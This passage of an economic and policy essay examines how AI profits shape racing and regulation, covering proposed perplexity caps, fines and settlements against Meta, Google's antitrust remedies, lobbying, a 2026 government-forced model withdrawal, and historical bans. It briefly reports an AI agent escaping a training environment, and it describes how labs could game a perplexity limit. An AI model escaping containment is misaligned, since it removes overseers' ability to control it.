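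The contest also isn't a good example of a clear payoff, because Google launched AI answers mainly to avoid losing users. In the two-company model, both companies still scale when b is 0 and s is 6, even though each loses 6. Companies can therefore race without a clear benefit from a better product, as long as they fear losing enough to a rival. A clear payoff matters most later, when somebody proposes that they stop.

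### How strong is the argument?

Better ranking doesn't require frontier models, so a limit on them would cost Meta's ads business little. This considerably weakens the argument that the payoff from ranking makes an AI race harder to slow. If anything, a company with a profitable feed would lose less from such a limit than a lab that earns its money by selling access to its best model. The payoff from ranking does give companies a reason to fight limits on chips, data or targeted advertising. But the main reason to oppose limits on frontier models is the payoff from those models, which is growing quickly as companies pay for coding tools and cloud services.

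Profits can also pay for safety. A rich company can hire safety researchers, delay a launch and survive a bad quarter, and a startup that is about to run out of money may be able to do none of these. But having money doesn't create a reason to spend it this way. If a company bears 5% of the external harm it causes, a dollar spent on safety pays for itself only if it prevents at least $20 of harm. That is true however large the company's profits are. (Many people at these companies do care about harm to others, so they may well spend more than this.)

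Spending on safety can also raise the total risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, making a technology somewhat safer sometimes leads states to use a more dangerous version than they would otherwise have risked, just as better brakes can encourage a driver to go faster. Past a certain level of safety, though, further improvements reduce the total risk.

Established companies have more to lose from a scandal than newcomers, and Google's caution before ChatGPT is consistent with this. Google also had a profitable search business that AI answers might replace. A company far ahead of its rivals has less to gain by hurrying, as Askell and colleagues note, so a secure leader may be the most careful developer. But Google became less careful when its lead came under threat, even though its size and reputation hadn't changed. It still had a large search business to protect, which now gave it a reason to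 move fast.

Finally, companies can be wrong about what they stand to gain. By StatCounter's estimate, Bing's share of searches worldwide rose by less than one percentage point in 2023, despite the publicity for its chatbot. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a December 2022 essay by AI Impacts co-founder Katja Grace, makes a broader version of this objection. It argues that people too readily assume a technology with great economic value can't be stopped. Societies have held back many promising technologies, including human cloning, nuclear power and some vaccine research. An AI that would probably kill its makers also isn't valuable to them, whatever it might earn first, so racing to build it would be a mistake even for a self-interested company.

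*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar case about countries, and argues that racing has severe problems even if one accepts much of the worldview of racing's supporters. If Grace is right, telling companies and governments the truth about the risks could slow a race even if their values stay the same.

This argument is persuasive about superintelligence, which could endanger the people building it and whose payoff nobody has seen, but less so about products that already make money. Governments banned human cloning when nobody was earning billions from it, whereas an executive who has seen an A/B test knows fairly well what a better ad ranker is worth. Some companies will also overestimate their gains and race just as hard as if they were right. The risk is greatest if frontier AI becomes very profitable year after year while its worst dangers remain hypothetical, since companies could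 then measure how much money they would lose by pausing but not how much harm a pause would prevent.

### The limits that labs proposed in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI labs, including senior executives, asked the U.S. government to help build the tools to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

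That is surprising if a high payoff puts companies in conflict with the public. One explanation is that these people now expect much greater harm. In the model, companies don't want a pact when the payoff b is 8 and the harm h is 10. When h is 100, they lose 7 each and want one, even though they still bear only 5% of the harm and wouldn't stop alone. A danger that could also harm the companies can therefore turn their conflict with the public back into a coordination problem.

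Another explanation is that companies give up nothing by calling for a pact until somebody offers one. OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with a safety-minded project that was close to building artificial general intelligence first, but Euronews (2026) reported that the company's 2026 principles no longer include that promise. In the model, a company that steps aside loses 4.5 while its rival gains, so OpenAI might prefer limits that apply to everyone.

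OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a way to set such limits on November 22. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed measuring models by their perplexity, which reflects how well they predict text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2. At 25% it would be 4, so lower is better. Labs would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit wouldn't apply to ad rankers, which don't predict text.

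Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores and acknowledged that they would help competitors see how advanced the company was. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing each other's progress makes a race between hostile teams more dangerous. But teams in the model can't make agreements, and real labs could hardly agree on a limit without knowing how advanced each of them is.

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made the proposal company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI said it had already paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after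 an agent escaped from a training environment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

Those omissions matter because a lab gains the most from scaling when its rivals have stopped. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes how a lab could cheat by training an excellent model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would look useless by that measure. An auditor would catch this trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from honest changes in training.

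Larsen and colleagues also worry that labs would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. A lab that later broke the agreement could then catch up very quickly, so the temptation to cheat would grow the longer the agreement lasted. They still think the limit would be worth adopting if a reasonable third party judged compliance, since even a temporary delay gives people more time to prepare.

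Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures too, offered to collaborate on shared measures, and agreed that labs must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. But he thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. Labs that could no longer improve pretraining would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

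The limit could miss large gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining scores, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines models that anyone can download. It estimates that among those with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did among the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading labs' models behave the same way, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress. It would probably slow progress less than that, because labs would move researchers and chips to training that the limit didn't cover.

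## What happens when governments restrict profitable AI products?

Governments have restricted search engines and recommender systems, but no major law or court order limits the size of a ranking model. Companies have kept investing under all of the existing rules, which mostly cover what feeds people can choose, what data a company must share with rivals, and how much it pays when its products cause harm.

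| What the rule covers | Example | Status | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | EU Digital Services Act | In force for the largest platforms since August 2023 | Small fines, no clear effect on revenue |
| Design | China's algorithm rules | In force since March 2022 | No clear effect on revenue |
| Data and competition | US remedies against Google | Ordered in September 2025, under appeal by both sides | Search revenue still growing |
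| Harm | Meta's settlement with US states | Approved in August 2026 | $9.89 billion charge, no cut in planned capital expenditure |
| Model release | US order to Anthropic | June 12 to July 1, 2026 | Two models withdrawn for 19 days |

### Rules about how feeds work

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has its strictest rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations, assess the risks their systems create, and offer a version of each feed that doesn't rely on a profile of the user. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue, which for Meta would be more than $12 billion. In December 2025, it issued its first DSA fine, €120 million against X, over paid checkmarks, the platform's ad archive and researchers' access to its data, none of which involves ranking.

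Most people never change a setting, so offering a feed that isn't personalized as an option probably costs a company very little. When Andrew Guess and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds around the 2020 American election, those users spent much less time in the apps. But if only 2% of people choose such a feed, and they spend 20% less time in the app, total use falls by just 0.4%. A company can also make the choice inconvenient. In October 2025 a Dutch court found that Meta's apps kept switching people back to the personalized feed, and ordered Meta to remember their choice. The maximum penalty for disobeying was €5 million, about as much as Meta earned every 12 minutes in 2026.

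The Commission's more recent cases concern ranking more directly. In January 2026 it began examining X's switch to a recommender based on Grok, xAI's language model. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations were addictive and broke the DSA. Either case could force a company to change its recommender. But TikTok might satisfy the Commission with screen-time breaks and a less addictive design, and keep enlarging the model behind its feed.

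China's rules are stricter on paper. Companies must let users turn off personalized recommendations, must not build algorithms that encourage addiction or excessive spending, and must register influential algorithms with the government. Fines are only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $14,000), though regulators can also order app stores to remove an app. According to press reports, revenue at ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, rose from about $85 billion in 2022 to about $120 billion in 2023. These figures don't show how much the rules cost ByteDance, but its business kept growing with the off switch in place.

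The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the size of models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, and the developer must then test the model, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Developers can still train models of any size. The rule wouldn't cover an ad ranker, however much compute it used, because an ad ranker isn't a general-purpose model. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommenders of the largest social networks to the Act's list of high-risk systems, but the final law left them out.

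American export controls may do more than any of these laws to hold back some ranking models. Since 2022 they have restricted which AI chips Chinese companies can buy, which limits the chips ByteDance can buy for ranking videos as well as for chatbots. But the controls have a mainly military purpose, and they don't stop Meta or Google from buying chips for their US data centers.

### Making Google share its data

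In September 2025, after Google lost the search monopoly case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser or Gemini app. The court also ordered Google to give qualified rivals part of its search index and some data on how people use its results. It refused to make Google sell Chrome, and it let Google keep paying Apple and others for default placement. Alphabet's shares rose about 9% the next day. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to withhold the data during the appeal. The Justice Department filed its own appeal in February.

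Any effect on Google's revenue is hard to find. Search revenue grew between 12% and 19% in each of the first three quarters of 2026, and Google had other explanations for the slower growth. Google's click data may not help rivals much, since Hunt Allcott and colleagues estimated that it would improve Bing's results only modestly.

The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires Google to offer rivals anonymized search data on fair terms. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to settle the details, including how Google should anonymize the data and whether companies that run AI chatbots are entitled to it. If they are, the rule will help AI developers compete with Google. This may be good for users, but it wouldn't slow an AI race, because rivals with better answers give Google a reason to improve its own faster.

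### Paying for harm

In August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico compared Meta's platforms to factories whose pollution is psychological harm to children (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Economists often use factory pollution to explain external harm, because a factory that doesn't pay for its smoke will produce too much of it.

A jury had already found that Meta broke the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty for each violation, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. At $5,000 per violation, the penalties came to $375 million. *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory* (Ortutay and Yu, 2026) reports that Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. The total of $942 million is less than 2% of Meta's 2025 profit, which *New Mexico attorney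 general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (Associated Press, 2026) puts at roughly $60 billion.

Biedscheid's ruling also showed a limit of American liability law. He rejected Meta's defense under Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and he could make Meta pay for the harm and add safeguards. But according to KANW (2026), a public radio station, he said more than once that Section 230 and the First Amendment prevented him from ordering changes to the algorithm Meta uses to rank posts.

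Later that month, Meta settled similar claims by nearly all the other states. The Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026) called the settlement the largest state consumer protection settlement with a single company outside the tobacco settlements of the 1990s. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists the main terms.

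- Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a default block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either one.
- Meta must mute notifications at night and during school hours, and hide the number of likes.
- Teenagers can choose a feed that isn't personalized.
- An independent auditor checks compliance and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

None of the published terms limits the size of a ranking model. The plain feed option affects ranking most directly, but it is one of the weakest terms because teenagers have to choose it, whereas the time limit applies unless a parent lifts it. Parents can require the plain feed, according to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026).

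Official announcements put the settlement's total at $17 billion to $18 billion, mainly because Texas made a separate agreement. American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) includes Texas in its $18 billion total. Meta says it will pay about $12.7 billion over ten years whatever its rivals do. Without Texas, the minimum is $12.1 billion, according to MLex (2026). Meta owes the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and make matching payments.

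This condition resembles the pact in the two-company model. A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, so Meta loses users if it acts alone. Meta has publicly urged its rivals to join, even though it would then pay more and its own default limit would drop to one hour. Meta may think that losing teenagers to TikTok would cost even more. It may also find the request easy to make because it gives up nothing extra until YouTube and TikTok agree.

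The settlement's effect on use will take time to appear. A federal judge approved it on August 26, and Meta has six months from then to change its products, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Meta may lose little revenue directly, since Mark Zuckerberg testified in February 2026 that teenagers brought in less than 1% of it. But Meta also wants teenagers to keep using its apps as adults, which is worth much more.

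### Large penalties and larger budgets

On October 21, another New Mexico judge, Francis Mathew, ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a case about privacy and deception rather than children's safety. The state had sued after Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained data from as many as 87 million Facebook users without their consent. Jurors found that 26 of 29 public statements by Meta and its leaders were misleading, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). They counted more than 43 million violations, based on how many people each statement had reached.

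At $5,000 each, the penalty could have been more than $219 billion. The state asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta wanted a cap of $3.45 billion. Meta says it is confident of winning on appeal, but if it loses, it will owe more. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the amount grows by 15% a year, which adds about $10 million a day.

The table compares these sums with Meta's results for the third quarter of 2026. The last column uses operating profit before the settlement charge, because comparing the penalties with revenue ignores Meta's costs and makes them look smaller than they are.

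| | Amount | Days of revenue | Days of operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico child-safety case | $0.94 billion | 1 | 4 |
| Third-quarter charge for the states' settlement | $9.89 billion | 14 | 40 |
| Maximum payments under the settlement, including Texas | $18 billion | 26 | 72 |
| New Mexico privacy case, before interest | $25 billion | 36 | 101 |

The charge and the settlement payments measure the same cost, so adding them would count it twice. The charge is smaller than the $12.7 billion that Meta is sure to pay, perhaps because most of the money is due years from now. Ten equal yearly payments totaling $12.7 billion are worth about $9.8 billion today at an interest rate of 5%.

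Investors hardly reacted to the orders. Meta's shares fell half a percent after the $567 million order and traded 2% higher after the $25 billion one, according to *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026). They rose further that evening, when Meta reported higher revenue than analysts expected. Investors may have feared a larger penalty, since Meta had disclosed that New Mexico might seek up to $62.85 billion.

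Meta didn't reduce its planned capital expenditure either. The midpoint of its forecast for 2026 rose with each quarterly report.

| Results | Legal news | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | Warning that trials over young users could bring a "material loss" | $125 billion to $145 billion |
| Second quarter | $2.4 billion in legal charges | $130 billion to $145 billion |
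| Third quarter | $9.89 billion charge, and the $25 billion order on the same day | $135 billion to $145 billion |

These figures come from Meta (2026) for the first quarter, Meta (2026) for the second and Xinhua for the third. They don't show that the penalties encouraged spending. Forecasts usually narrow during the year, and Meta attributed its increase in the spring to more expensive components and data centers. But Meta had spent a little over $85 billion by the end of September, according to The Straits Times, so it still planned to spend at least $50 billion in the last three months, or roughly $4 billion a week. One week of that spending is more than twice what the settlement could cost Meta in an average year.

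Meta's plans for 2027 will be a better test of whether the rulings reduce scaling, because it had probably committed to most of its 2026 equipment before them. But there is no obvious reason for these penalties to reduce scaling, since they punish past conduct and cost the same whether Meta's next ranking model is larger or smaller. Liability would discourage scaling only if Meta expected larger models to cause more harm and expected to pay for that harm.

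### Did Apple's tracking limits lead to larger models?

Apple's 2021 privacy rules for the iPhone probably cost Meta more revenue than any government's law had. From April of that year, apps had to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and most people refused. If someone saw an ad for running shoes on Instagram and then bought them on the shop's website, Meta often couldn't connect the two events. Meta therefore lost many of the examples it had used to train its models to predict purchases.

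In February 2022 David Wehner, then Meta's finance chief, estimated that Apple's policy change would reduce Meta's revenue that year by about $10 billion, or roughly 8%. Outsiders couldn't check this, and Meta was campaigning against the policy at the time. But an experiment by Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, suggests that data from outside Meta's apps was valuable. They compared campaigns for the same advertisers with and without this data. Without it, the median cost of gaining an extra customer rose 37%, from $43.88 to $60.19.

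On the call where Wehner gave his estimate, Zuckerberg said Meta was rebuilding much of its advertising system because less data was available. In 2023 the company introduced Lattice, a single large model that learns from many kinds of ads and goals, in place of a separate model for each. Pooling the data this way makes sense when each kind of ad has fewer recorded purchases.

Extra compute alone can't make up for losing much data. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, ten times as much compute typically lowered prediction error by only about 0.1%. If losing data raised the error by 0.3%, Meta would need about a thousand times as much compute to offset it, which is impractical. A company in that position also has to find better model designs or other data, such as purchases made inside its own apps.

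Meta's ad revenue fell by 1% in 2022, then grew by 16% in 2023. Meta seems to have successfully replaced data with AI, but other changes may also explain the growth. Revenue from advertisers in China, including the shopping companies Temu and Shein, rose from $7.4 billion to $13.7 billion. The increase was about a third of the total growth. Meta was also showing more ads in Reels. Snap, a much smaller company that faced the same restrictions, had almost no revenue growth in 2023. Its size may have made the data harder to replace, though Snap had other problems too.

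Meta's capital expenditure is also only weak evidence that Apple's tracking limits led it to build larger models. It rose from $19 billion in 2021 to $32 billion in 2022, then fell to $28 billion in 2023. Zuckerberg attributed the large chip orders in 2022 to Reels rather than to Apple. The tracking limits gave Meta a good reason to improve its models, and its engineers seem to have done so, but the public evidence doesn't show how much larger the models became as a result. Losing data can also make scaling less attractive, because a large model has fewer examples to learn from.

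### From profit to political influence

A company that expects to earn billions from a product has a reason to oppose limits on it, and can usually afford to lobby against them. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in the United States in 2025, which is a little over an hour of its revenue. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track corporate influence, estimated in 2025 that technology companies spent €151 million a year lobbying the EU.

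Companies and investors have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favors light regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The New York Times reported in early 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports AI safeguards.

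The amount companies spent on lobbying doesn't show how much they influenced policy. In 2025 large technology companies lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Republicans had included in a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the industry part of what it had asked for. But Trump had his own reasons to want a single national policy, so the order isn't proof that the lobbying worked.

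The delays to the EU's AI Act are similar. Its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In November the Commission proposed postponing most of these rules until December 2027. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, which the Commission gave as a reason for the delay. The American government was also pressing Europe to weaken its technology rules. Lobbying probably contributed, but nobody has shown that the Commission would have kept to the original date without it.

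An earlier stage of the same law provides stronger evidence of influence than spending totals do, because a specific request was followed by a matching change in the text. In 2023 Time published a document in which OpenAI had told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Time reported that lawmakers later dropped wording that would have treated general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. However, other companies were making the same argument. Profit from ranking ads was not the main issue in any of these cases.

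AI investment can affect politics even without lobbying, because governments want economic growth. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, though they made up 4% of the economy. He cautioned that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced some growth elsewhere. In November 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, openly treated AI investment as a reason not to restrain AI. He cited a newspaper's estimate that the investment accounted for half of growth, warned that a reversal would risk a recession, and added, "We can't afford to go backwards."

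### The models withdrawn in June 2026

Yet a few months later, the same administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were profitable. The Commerce Department used export controls to do this on June 12, 2026, and the models became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis of these events, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had called for a voluntary system of early government access and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

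This is strong evidence that governments can restrict AI even when the payoff is large. The government didn't need a new law, and it acted despite the income from the models and the economy's dependence on AI investment.

The withdrawal is weaker evidence that a government could slow the whole AI race. It lasted 19 days and applied to one company, so customers could turn to its rivals and the risk to the wider economy was small. Anthropic had also been in a public dispute with the administration over military uses of its models, and a company with better relations might have received gentler treatment. A long restriction on every frontier lab would threaten far more investment and give the labs a shared reason to fight it.

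### CFCs and leaded gasoline

Governments have ended the sale of very profitable products before. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the evidence and opposed regulation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing.

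In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, countries agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to end it. The treaty restricted trade with countries that refused to join, which made staying out less profitable. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue, and it expected to sell more expensive replacements. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that this was partly why DuPont came to support international limits.

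Leaded gasoline took much longer to disappear. American companies began selling it in 1923 because lead stopped engines from knocking. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the following year, but the industry kept selling it and paid for much of the research on its safety. Use of leaded gasoline fell when carmakers began fitting catalytic converters in 1975 to meet pollution limits. Lead ruins the converters, so new cars needed unleaded fuel.

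A national survey then found that the average level of lead in Americans' blood had fallen by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, as lead in gasoline declined. This made the harm much harder to deny. The Environmental Protection Agency cut the lead allowed in leaded gasoline by about 90% in 1985 and 1986. Some producers kept fighting restrictions in other countries. In 2010 Innospec, a maker of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in Britain to conspiring to bribe Indonesian officials so that the country would keep buying it. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded gasoline for cars.

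| | CFCs | Leaded gasoline | Larger ranking models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Other refrigerants | Unleaded gasoline | Slightly less accurate models | Less capable models |
| Evidence of harm | Ozone hole | Lead in people's blood | Disputed, and hard to link to size | Some incidents, but the worst harms are still predictions |
| Producers | A few chemical companies | A few additive makers, many refineries | A few very large companies | A few labs |

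Substitutes seem to have mattered most. Drivers could still drive and people could still keep food cold, so governments weren't asking voters to give up much. Measuring the harm also helped, although regulators acted against some uses of both products before they had the clearest evidence. Having few producers made the rules easier to enforce, but that isn't enough to bring about a ban. A few companies make most of the world's cigarettes, and governments still allow them decades after scientists showed that smoking causes cancer. An industry with few companies can also organize its lobbying more easily.

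The comparison has serious limits. These two products are famous partly because governments succeeded in restricting them, so they are weak evidence of how often such efforts fail. Dangerous models are also harder to identify than CFCs, which inspectors can detect by testing a can of gas, and a company can copy a model to a data center in another country.

Ranking models should be easier to limit than frontier models if substitutes matter most. If each tenfold increase in compute raises Meta's ad revenue by 0.5%, cutting the compute for ranking by 90% would cost Meta about $1.3 billion a year, and most users would barely notice. But governments have little reason to impose such a limit, because smaller models can also recommend scam ads and keep teenagers up at night.
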